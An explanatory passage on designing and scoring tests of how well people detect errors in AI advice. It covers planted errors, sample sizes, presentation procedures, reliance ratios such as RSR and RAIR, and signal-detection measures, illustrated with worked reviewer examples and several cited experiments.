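Reviewer C caught 12 of the 20 planted errors. Reviewer B, who tossed a coin, caught 8, with an interval from 22% to 61%. C's interval overlaps B's a lot, so 20 errors are too few to show reliably that C catches more than B. The test would need about 97 planted errors per reviewer to have an 80% chance of telling a true catch rate of 60% from one of 40%, assuming independent answers and the usual 5% significance level.

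A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that someone reliably catches errors. A person who catches all five planted errors might still miss as many as 45% of similar ones, by the one-sided 95% bound that Peh and colleagues use for a related purpose. To show by the same bound that they miss fewer than 5%, the person would have to catch all the errors in a test with at least 59.

Groups are easier to measure than individuals, because 20 people who each see five errors make 100 decisions on wrong advice. Those decisions carry less information than 100 independent ones, since a careful person tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 100 decisions carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. If everyone sees the same five errors, the result may reflect those errors more than the people, so it is better to draw each person's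 errors from a larger pool.

### Tests with many errors and tools with few

Most tests contain far more errors than a good tool would make. The AI in the used-car experiment was wrong on 25% of listings, and half of the breast-imaging estimates were wrong. Sánchez notes that the error rate in a well-known mammography experiment, 12 wrong suggestions in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Tests use high error rates because lower ones require many more cases. Collecting 20 errors takes 40 cases at a 50% error rate, 400 at 5% and 1,000 at 2%.

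A high error rate changes how people should use advice. In a yes/no task with both answers equally common, advice that is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that people may do worse with automation than without it once its reliability falls below about 70–75%. Many experiments therefore give people advice they might do better to ignore.

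Final scores would not apply to a more accurate tool, even if people behaved the same way. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants made about two needless overrides for each justified one. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and participants had overridden the same shares of right and wrong advice, the ratio would have been nearly 14 to one and final accuracy about 71%.

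People would probably behave differently, though, because they would learn that the advice was good, question it less, and so catch a smaller share of its errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. In a study by Gegoff and colleagues, people using the more detailed display rejected 76% of wrong recommendations when the advice was 65% reliable, and 65% when it was 90% reliable. Reliability made no difference with the plainer display, and its overall effect could have been due to chance. The estimates are also rough, because each person saw at most 12 wrong recommendations at 90% reliability.

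The same experiment suggests that comparisons between displays may not carry over to a system with different reliability. With the less reliable system, people who saw the plainer display rejected too much right advice, and the more detailed display made people much better at accepting it. With the more reliable system, over-rejection was less of a problem, so the detailed display had less room to help.

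*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the error rate more widely, in an experiment with a language model's diagram tool. The 577 participants each saw ten attempts by the tool, of which one, three or five failed, and then bid for the chance to use it. A successful diagram earned $0.50. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If people had based their bids on the success rate they saw, the average would have fallen by 20 cents between the first group and the last, so they noticed the errors but reacted weakly. Whether the failures came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to bids. However, bids measure how willing people are to use the tool, not whether they would spot its next mistake.

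Evidence on very rare errors comes mostly from other inspection tasks. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. The experimenters told them beforehand what proportion of the images showed one. When the proportion was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and they missed fewer when it was higher. Some of this difference is sensible, since people should require stronger evidence to report a rare target. Taking a majority vote among seven students did not help and seemed to increase the misses slightly, because each student was already more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

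Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical image-labelling platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images people had to label, and either 20% or 50% of the practice images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half the practice images showed them. By analogy, practising on AI advice that is wrong half the time might make people more willing to override the AI in their real work, whether or not they get better at recognising errors.

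A catch rate measured when 25–50% of the advice is wrong therefore probably overestimates the catch rate for a tool that seldom errs. None of these experiments tested AI advice that was wrong 1% or 2% of the time. One could do so by giving each of 500 people 50 cases with a single planted error, and varying its position from person to person. One decision on wrong advice per person is too little to measure individuals, but the 500 decisions together would give a fairly precise rate for the group.

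### When the AI favours one answer

The direction of the advice needs balancing as well as the error rate. If every wrong recommendation to the insurer's handlers is to pay, a handler can catch them all by refusing every claim. Both the wrong and the right advice should therefore include some recommendations to pay and some to refuse.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied what happens when an AI leans towards one answer. They asked 46 people in the UK to decide from a list of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. One model had learned from equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly from dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often. Participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model. The error rate was thus 50% with both, and only the pattern of errors differed.

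Relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that people changed to the AI's right answer, was 55% with the balanced model but only 12% with the dengue-heavy one. Relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers they kept when the AI was wrong, was 58% with the balanced model and 75% with the dengue-heavy one. People were rejecting nearly all of the dengue-heavy model's advice, including advice that would have corrected their mistakes. A test containing only wrong advice would have missed this and suggested that people used better judgement with the biased model.

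Participants may have had good reason to doubt diagnoses of dengue, because the instructions described it as very rare, with only six locally caught cases reported in Europe. By the information standard, that doubt was sensible even when the diagnosis was right. Many patients in the test did have dengue, however, and this mismatch may account for much of the size of the effect. The experiment still shows convincingly that the pattern of errors can change reliance when the error rate stays the same. Experimenters can avoid the mismatch by making sure the instructions fit the cases.

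### How one error affects the next decision

People who have just seen the AI make a mistake may judge its next recommendation differently. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes led to scepticism and under-reliance later. But *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which the order of right and wrong suggestions made no difference to whether physicians accepted later ones.

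Good advice can also affect how people treat later advice. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking an AI system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The mammography experiment deliberately used this effect, opening with ten correct suggestions to build credibility. This is reasonable for studying a tool people already trust, but the results won't apply to their first week with a new one.

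Shuffling the cases keeps any of them from consistently benefiting from its position. Gegoff and colleagues gave each shuffled order to one participant from each group, so that order could not explain differences between the groups. To measure carry-over directly, an experimenter can give half the participants wrong advice on the fifth case and the other half right advice, then compare how the two halves handle identical advice later.

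Advice on earlier cases can affect people's first judgement of a new one. In the dengue experiment, people who used the dengue-heavy model became more likely, as the trials went on, to suspect dengue in a new patient before seeing the model's advice on that patient. Their first judgements were therefore no longer a baseline for how people judge without AI. An experimenter who needs that baseline should collect some first judgements before showing any advice.

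Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects of using an algorithm repeatedly. For example, reviewers might score 76% if they never have the AI, 84% when they first get it, 80% once they are used to it and 72% if they then lose it.

- The immediate effect is what the AI does on first use: 84 − 76 = +8 points.
- The habituation effect is what changes as people get used to it: 80 − 84 = −4 points.
- The skilling effect is what earlier use does to people who no longer have the AI: 72 − 76 = −4 points.
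- The global effect compares always having the AI with never having it: 80 − 76 = +4 points, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.

Many trials instead switch the AI on or off at random for each case. Every participant is then partly used to the AI, whether it is on or off. If half the exposure has half the effect, they will score 82% with it and 74% without it. The measured gain is 8 points, twice the true global effect. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

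Their proposed design gives some people the AI throughout and others no AI, while the rest start or stop using it at different times. It can estimate all four effects, but less precisely for the same number of people. They developed it to compare AI with no AI in yes/no decisions, using an algorithm that doesn't change. Planted errors raise the same problem, because a person's answer on case 60 may depend on what happened in the first 59.

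### Suspicion, deception and real people

Participants who suspect a trap will probably check more carefully than they would at work, so their catch rate will be too high. Frequent or crude errors make suspicion more likely. At the end, before explaining the study, experimenters can ask participants whether anything about the advice seemed strange. Dropping everyone who says yes would tend to remove the people who caught the most errors, since they have the most reason to be suspicious. It is safer to report results with and without those who say yes.

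Researchers can plant errors without lying. Gegoff and colleagues told participants that even the highly reliable system was imperfect and might occasionally recommend the wrong vehicle. Such a warning may make people more alert, but an employer introducing a real tool ought to give one anyway. Von Felten and colleagues deceived people more actively, with a cover story about a company testing two screening tools. They also offered a bonus for accuracy but paid it to everyone. Afterwards they explained the true purpose and gave participants another explicit chance to withdraw.

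The debriefing should also list each planted error with the right answer, because a doctor who accepted a false claim about a drug may remember the claim and forget that it came from an experiment. It should say who planted the errors, or staff may go back to work distrusting a real tool for mistakes it never made. Staff need to know beforehand whether their manager will see their individual scores, because that affects whether they can freely agree to take part.

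The studies by Dusunceli Atman et al. and Cusacovich et al. used fictional patients, so no wrong answer could affect anyone's care. An organisation that wants to test people during live work can put fictional or closed cases in the queue, as airports do with fake threats in luggage scans, and make sure nobody acts on the results. It should not plant errors in the advice on real cases and rely on the reviewer to catch them, because even reviewer C, the best of the four, would let through eight of 20 such errors.

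## Recording decisions and counting overrides

Once the cases and the advice are ready, the evaluator has to choose when to show people the advice and what to record about each decision.

### Three procedures

In the sequential procedure, which the four reviewers followed, people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical recent example. Participants read a profile of somebody, made a yes/no prediction about them and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, which showed whether they had read the explanation. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again. With two answers per case, the evaluator can see every change of mind directly.

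In the concurrent procedure, the case and the advice appear together and the person answers once. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer it because many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the AI's. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, add that showing the advice immediately saves time. The evaluator can still count how often people accepted or overrode right and wrong advice, because the count requires only the advice, the final answer and the truth. But the record doesn't show whether a person would have given the same answer without the advice. Reviewer C accepted the advice 80 times, but had already given the same answer in 64 of those cases and switched in only 16. A concurrent record would show only the 80 acceptances.

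The third procedure gives advice only on request. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 80 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In half the trials, participants saw the AI's verdict only if they pressed a key. This procedure shows when people want help, but in some trials the person never sees the advice and so neither accepts nor overrides it. The evaluator needs to count those trials separately. Participants followed the advice more often when they had asked for it. This doesn't show that asking makes people more trusting, because the same result would be expected if they mostly asked when they were unsure.

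Of the 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found that 20 used the sequential procedure and four used the concurrent one, so at least two used both. They give no separate count for advice on request. Their figures probably overstate how common first judgements are in research on AI advice, because they included only studies with a behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require a first judgement.

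### How a first judgement changes the second

A person who has already worked through a case is better prepared to question the advice, but may also be reluctant to abandon the answer they just gave. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge both effects and suspect that the second, known as anchoring, helps explain why participants in their experiment rarely switched to correct advice.

Kokje and colleagues tested a procedure in which people saw advice only after making a first judgement that contradicted it. People were less likely to follow this advice than advice they saw immediately. They were more confident when rejecting wrong advice, but less confident when accepting correct advice. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the procedures in any of the three experiments. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance,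 which looks more like general distrust than better judgement.

Whether people see the AI's advice before or after the evidence can matter even when nobody records a first answer. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw an AI summary after reading customers' reviews often did not revise their opinion at all, and they agreed with the summary more when it came first. The concurrent procedure can therefore also influence decisions, since people may anchor on the AI's answer instead of their own. It is sensible to test people with the procedure they will use at work. If claims handlers will see the advice as soon as they open a file, a test that makes them commit to an answer first will probably underestimate how often they accept wrong advice.

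### Estimating missing first judgements

A control group without AI can stand in for first judgements that nobody collected. Suppose one group answers the 100 cases of the running example unaided, and is right on 16 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong and 60 of the 80 where it is right. A comparable group sees the advice at once and is right on 12 of the 20 and 72 of the 80. Where the AI was wrong, people kept 12 of the 16 right answers they would have given alone, or 75%. Where it was right, the advice corrected 12 of the 20 answers they would have got wrong, or 60%. These ratios match C's.

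The calculation assumes that the groups are equally able and that nobody abandons an answer the AI confirms. Tejeda and colleagues also make the second assumption, in a more detailed model. Their participants sorted noisy images into 16 categories, alternating between blocks with and without AI, and every image appeared under both conditions. The model uses the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and from these the chance that the person would get the image right alone. It then infers how often the person switched to the AI's answer, letting this vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy. The results resembled the switching the researchers observed directly in a separate sequential experiment.

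That is good evidence for the method in this kind of task, but the method estimates tendencies and cannot show whether the AI changed somebody's mind in a particular case. Schemmer and colleagues suggest another substitute with the same limitation: build a model from answers people gave without AI and use its predictions as first judgements.

### Agreement, switches and movement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

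agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions

C's is 80%. The switch rate leaves out the cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start:

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

A switches to the AI's advice in all 36 disagreements, B in 18 (50%), C in 16 (44%) and D in none. Eight of the 22 studies in the review report this rate. It measures how much the AI influenced decisions, but not whether that influence was good. B and C switch about equally often, but 12 of C's 16 switches are to correct advice, compared with 10 of B's 18.

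For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If somebody guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, sees advice of 600 and settles on 450, they have moved 50 beans across a gap of 200, a weight of 0.25. The review by Raees and Papangelis inverts this fraction, which would give 4. The vertical bars remove the direction, so a person who moved away from the advice, to 350, would also score 0.25. Without the bars, that person would score −0.25. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and in a yes/no task it can only be 0 or 1. A higher weight isn't necessarily better. If the jar actually holds 420 beans, moving from 400 to 450 increased the error from 20 to 30.

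Over-reliance and under-reliance rates do take account of whether the advice was right:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice overridden ÷ all right advice

C's rates are 8 out of 20, or 40%, and 8 out of 80, or 10%. But researchers use the same names for different fractions. Raees and Papangelis give a definition of over-reliance that counts only right first answers that the AI's advice turned wrong, and divides them by all initial disagreements. For C that is 4 out of 36, or 11%. Dividing the same 4 by the 16 cases in which C was first right and the AI wrong gives 25%. C's over-reliance could therefore be reported as 40%, 25% or 11%, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which fraction each one uses.

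### The four outcomes of a disagreement

In a yes/no task, the first judgement, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first judgement matches the advice. If the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, and if they change it, they have relied on neither.

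That leaves four outcomes, all starting from a disagreement. The table shows how often each occurs among the four reviewers.

| First judgement | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 0 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 20 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
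| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 0 | 10 | 8 | 20 |

The first two outcomes are the only ways a disagreement can end when the person was first right, and the last two are the only ways it can end when the AI was. Each pair gives a ratio:

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

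| Reviewer | RSR | RAIR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always yields | 0 ÷ 16 = 0 | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 | 1 |
| B, yields at random | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 | 1 |
| C, chooses | 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75 | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 | 1.35 |
| D, never yields | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 | 0 ÷ 20 = 0 | 1 |

### Why one ratio is not enough

By RSR alone, D is perfect, and by RAIR alone, A is. Neither of them weighed the advice. Someone who keeps their first answer in 70% of disagreements, whichever side is right, will on average have an RSR of 0.7 and a RAIR of 0.3. The two ratios add up to 1 for anyone who decides this way, whatever the percentage, and only a sum above 1 suggests that the person can tell the cases apart. (Discrimination and threshold, written d' and c, separate this ability from stubbornness more formally.)

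The experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the ratios shows why this matters. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed the answers of 199. Each person judged 16 reviews, half of them with wrong advice. When the advice came without explanations, RSR was 71.9% and RAIR 29.6%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But people who kept about 71% of their first answers at random would get almost the same figures, adding up to 100% instead of the 101.5% observed.

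When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant increase, while RSR barely changed at 69.5%. The two then added up to about 108%, so the explanations may have helped people choose a little better. People had little basis for choosing, since their first judgements were right only about 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Nine of the 22 studies in the review report RSR and ten report RAIR, so at least one reports RAIR without RSR. The gap is wider for the older measures, with 13 studies reporting over-reliance and eight reporting under-reliance.

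Even both ratios together do not show whether a person improves on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues derive the condition for that, assuming nobody changes an answer the AI confirms:

RSR × cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong > (1 − RAIR) × cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

For C, the left side is 0.75 × 16 = 12 and the right side is 0.4 × 20 = 8, which gives the gain of four points. Suppose C switches to a better AI, and C's first answer is now right in only 8 of 36 disagreements instead of 16. With the same ratios, C would make 6 justified overrides and about 11 needless ones, and would score five points less than the AI. An evaluator therefore needs to report the number of cases behind each ratio along with the ratio itself.

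### Few cases, and different ones for each person

Those numbers are often small. C's RSR is based on 16 decisions and its RAIR on 20, although the test had 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 90% for C's RSR and from 28% to 72% for B's. In the hotel experiment, a typical participant had only about four cases that counted towards RSR, so one decision changed their score by roughly 25 percentage points.

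*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 initial disagreements between 27 participants and the AI. Across the group, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's. But participants averaged fewer than eight disagreements each, even before dividing them by who was right, which would be far too few to rank individuals.

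RSR is undefined for someone whose initial answer is never right when the AI is wrong. Averaging individual RSRs leaves these people out, and they may be the ones who most need help. Pooling all the decisions includes everyone but gives more weight to people who often disagree with the AI.

The ratios also depend on which cases each person got wrong at first, so two people can take the same test and be scored on different cases. Suppose a novice starts with the wrong answer in 40 cases where the AI is right. Thirty are easy enough that the novice can usually see that the AI is right, and the novice switches in 27 of them. The other ten are hard, and the novice switches in three, for a RAIR of 30 out of 40, or 75%. An expert gets the 30 easy cases right alone, starts wrong only in the ten hard ones, and also switches in three, for a RAIR of 30%. The expert's score is much lower even though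 the two behaved identically in the ten cases that both got wrong at first.

Training can also lower people's RAIR without making them any worse at using advice. If a course turns novices into experts, for example, their RAIR may fall from 75% to 30%. An evaluator can check for this by comparing people only on cases they all got wrong at first, though that leaves even fewer decisions to count.

### Failed overrides and shared errors

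Ten of the 22 studies in the review used tasks with more than two possible answers, where the four outcomes no longer cover every disagreement. Suppose a patient has dengue, the doctor first says influenza and the AI says a cold. If the doctor sticks with influenza, they have rejected wrong advice but are still wrong. This failed override counts towards neither RSR nor RAIR, because neither the doctor nor the AI was right. If another doctor first says dengue, then changes to influenza after the AI suggests a cold, the formula for RSR counts this as a failure to keep the right answer. Calling it over-reliance would be misleading, because the doctor did not follow the AI. Counting failed overrides separately from the two ratios avoids both problems.

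Leaving out cases of initial agreement also leaves out every error that the person shares with the AI. D has a perfect RSR but accepted wrong advice in four cases, because D's first judgement was wrong in the same way. If D had shared 12 of the AI's 20 errors and resisted the other eight, D's RSR would still be 1, even though D would have accepted 60% of the wrong advice.

These may be the most important cases in the test for an organisation that relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues have a good reason to exclude them, since the AI's advice did not lead anyone to abandon a right answer. RSR therefore measures how people respond when the AI contradicts them, and the over-reliance rate for all wrong advice is a better guide to how many of the AI's errors they miss.

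### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort these disagreements over definitions into three views. Ten of the 22 studies use the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final answer. Another ten use the appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, which includes only initial disagreements. The remaining two use the dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, which includes all eight patterns and measures whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The table applies all three views to reviewer C's 100 cases.

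| First judgement | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | C's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 8 |
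| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance | 60 |

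C's record contains eight cases of over-reliance under the traditional view and four under the appropriateness view, because only the traditional view counts the four shared errors. The dominance view has the most complete list, but its term for switching to right advice, "beneficial over-reliance", is unfortunate because most researchers use "over-reliance" only for a mistake.

### Attempts at a single score

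A manager who wants to rank reviewers will probably ask for one number. Schemmer and colleagues keep RSR and RAIR separate, and add a yes/no test of whether the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Only C passes among the four reviewers. Beating both is a sensible goal, but the test doesn't distinguish a reviewer who narrowly fails from one who does terribly.

Five of the 22 studies instead report accuracy after initial disagreement, the share of disagreements that end in the right answer. C scores 67% (24 out of 36), A 56%, B 50% and D 44%. This measure averages RSR and RAIR, weighting each by the number of cases behind it. A does better than B only because the AI was right in more of the disagreements than the reviewers were, so the measure still favours deference to a good AI. An unweighted average avoids that, giving 0.5 to A, B and D and 0.675 to C.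 But a reviewer with an RSR of 0.9 and a RAIR of 0.45 would also get 0.675, and would need different help than C does.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, object that RSR and RAIR are less precise because they use only part of the data, and propose odds ratios that use all the cases. Their measure of automation bias divides the odds of over-reliance by the odds of correct self-reliance. C has 4 cases of over-reliance and 12 of correct self-reliance out of 100, which gives (4 ÷ 96) ÷ (12 ÷ 88), or about 0.31. A value of 1 means the two outcomes are equally common, as they are for B. (The paper equates 1 with an RSR of zero, but its formula gives 1 at an RSR of 0.5.) The matching measure of self-anchoring bias divides the odds of under-reliance by the odds of correct AI reliance, and is about 0.64 for C.

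The larger denominator doesn't add much information. If C and the AI agreed on another 900 cases, C's automation bias would change only from 0.31 to 0.33, and the evidence would still consist of the 16 decisions in which C was initially right and the AI was wrong.

Campagner and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance, which uses changes in confidence to include cases where the person and the AI initially agree. A decision counts as appropriate if the person switches to right advice, keeps a right answer against wrong advice, or corrects an error they shared with the AI. It also counts if they become more confident when the AI confirms a right answer, or less confident when it makes the same error they did. The score is the number of appropriate decisions divided by the total number of recommendations.

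This is an ingenious way to detect influence when no answer changes, but changes in confidence can easily outweigh everything else in the score. C earns 24 points from disagreements and D earns 16. Suppose C is already certain of the 60 right answers that the AI confirms, so C's confidence cannot rise, while D is hesitant and gains confidence in all 60. Even if C becomes less confident in all four shared errors, C scores 28 out of 100 and D scores at least 76.

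Another measure, appropriate influence, corrects the score for chance. It is 1 when every decision is appropriate and 0 when people do as well as they would if their final decisions were unrelated to the AI's and their confidence rose or fell at random. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies in which clinicians answered before seeing advice. The studies involved 274 participants judging endoscopy videos, seven orthopaedists reading X-rays, 21 medical professionals reading heart traces (ECGs) and 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans.

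| Measure | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Decisions changed after the advice | 8% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |
| Odds of error before advice ÷ odds after | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |

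The table gives another reason not to rely on agreement. The MRI and X-ray readers agreed with the AI about equally often, but the X-ray readers changed their answers four times as often. The radiologists behaved much like D, rarely giving up a right answer and usually rejecting advice that would have corrected a wrong one. Campagner and colleagues recommend making them more aware of what the AI can do. But the radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the AI 80%, so following it more often would have gained them almost nothing unless they could also recognise when it was right.

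The single scores are less convincing. Appropriate influence is negative for the X-ray study, which is supposed to mean worse than chance, yet the odds of error halved after the orthopaedists saw the advice, the largest improvement of the four. With seven people and 12 images, that improvement is uncertain, but it is hard to see why a score for good use of advice should be negative when the odds of error fell. A study can avoid this problem by reporting how often each of the eight patterns occurred. In a yes/no task, readers can use those eight numbers to calculate every measure based on right and wrong answers. Only the measures that use confidence require more data.

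## Separating good judgement from general distrust

Signal detection theory, long used in research on perception, measures a reviewer's discrimination and threshold separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people overseeing AI.

### Doubt and the threshold for acting on it

*Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains the theory using doctors deciding whether to refer patients with suspected cancer. Each patient gives the doctor a stronger or weaker impression that a referral is needed, and the doctor refers when that impression passes a cut-off. Patients who need a referral give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so no cut-off leads to the right decision for every patient. A stricter cut-off avoids some needless referrals but misses more patients who need one.

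AI advice can be treated in the same way. Each recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt, and wrong advice usually causes more of it. The reviewer overrides when the doubt passes a threshold. The signal to detect is wrong advice, which gives the four outcomes their traditional names:

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Hit | Miss |
| Right advice | False alarm | Correct rejection |

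("Correct rejection" is a confusing name here, because the reviewer accepts the advice. What they reject is the idea that something is wrong with it.)

Let H be the share of wrong advice that the reviewer overrides, and F the share of right advice that they override. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The same step in percentage points changes z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10.

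The standard model assumes that doubt about right advice and doubt about wrong advice follow two bell curves of the same width. Discrimination, d', is the distance between their centres. Someone with a d' of 0 overrides right and wrong advice equally often. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres. A positive c means the person is reluctant to override, and a negative c means they override readily. When c is 0, the share of wrong advice they follow equals the share of right advice they override.

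Papers use different sign conventions for c. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, uses the convention above. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit, so a positive c there means reluctance to accept. d' is the same under both conventions.

### What the four reviewers' scores show

Reviewer C overrode 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations (60%) and 8 of the 80 right ones (10%). The z values for these rates are 0.25 and −1.28, so d' is 1.53 and c is 0.51. The table gives the corresponding figures for B and D. Reviewer A's scores need a correction because A never overrode anything and z is infinite at 0%.

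| Reviewer | H | F | d' | c | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, yields at random | 40% | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 78 |
| C, chooses | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 84 |
| D, never yields | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 | 76 |

D catches 16 errors and C catches 12, but their d' is almost the same, and the difference comes from D's lower threshold for overriding the advice. Scoring people by the number of errors they catch would make D's greater suspicion look like better judgement.

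Peh and colleagues designed their hiring test to separate good judgement from general distrust. Candidates check a draft containing both unsupported and true statements. Correcting an error is a hit, and changing a true statement is a false alarm. Catching the errors and leaving correct content alone are separate objectives, and a candidate has to meet both to pass. Refusing or cancelling something that no written rule forbids is also a false alarm. The candidate should instead take the matter to whoever is responsible for the decision.

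This design is sound and easier to explain to candidates than d'. However, Peh and colleagues, who work for the institute developing the test commercially, have tried the grading rules only on simulated candidates. They also describe over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, which is only part of the problem. Someone who is poor at telling right advice from wrong will accept a lot of wrong advice even with the best possible threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

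### How much of d' is the person's own skill

D never weighs the advice but has almost the same d' as C, because D is fairly good at the task and so disagrees with wrong advice more often than with right advice. Even B, who settles disagreements by tossing a coin, has a d' of 0.90. A high d' therefore doesn't show that somebody weighed the advice, and an expert who never reads it may have a higher d' than a novice who uses it well.

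If the evaluator recorded first judgements, they can calculate d' from the disagreements alone. H is then relative self-reliance, and F is 1 minus relative AI reliance. B's rates are both 50%, so d' is 0. C's are 75% and 40%, which gives a d' of 0.93. A and D treat every disagreement alike, so they show no discrimination either. This version measures only how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's but, like the two ratios, it uses fewer decisions and leaves out errors the person and the AI share.

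The d' calculated over all cases still helps show how a person holds back from overriding. B and C both override only about half as often as D. B chooses at random when to follow the AI despite disagreeing, and has a d' of 0.90, compared with D's 1.52. C follows the AI mostly in the disagreements where it was right, and has a d' of 1.53 with a much stricter threshold for overriding.

### A fuller display that changed only the threshold

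The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows how a change of threshold can look like better judgement. Each participant judged 16 listings from a pool of 64, using photographs, specifications and the asking price. Three car experts had already decided which prices were reasonable. The AI, GPT-5.1, had assessed every listing three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both.

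Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups of 60, all of which saw the overall verdict. One group saw nothing else, one also saw the two separate verdicts, one also saw an explanation of the overall verdict, and one saw all three verdicts with an explanation of each. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formulas to each group's combined decisions.

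| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

d' rises by 0.07 from the plainest display to the fullest, which is about half its standard error if we treat every decision as independent. The threshold rises by 0.25, nearly four times its standard error. The fuller display made people more reluctant to override and had no clear effect on their ability to tell which advice was wrong.

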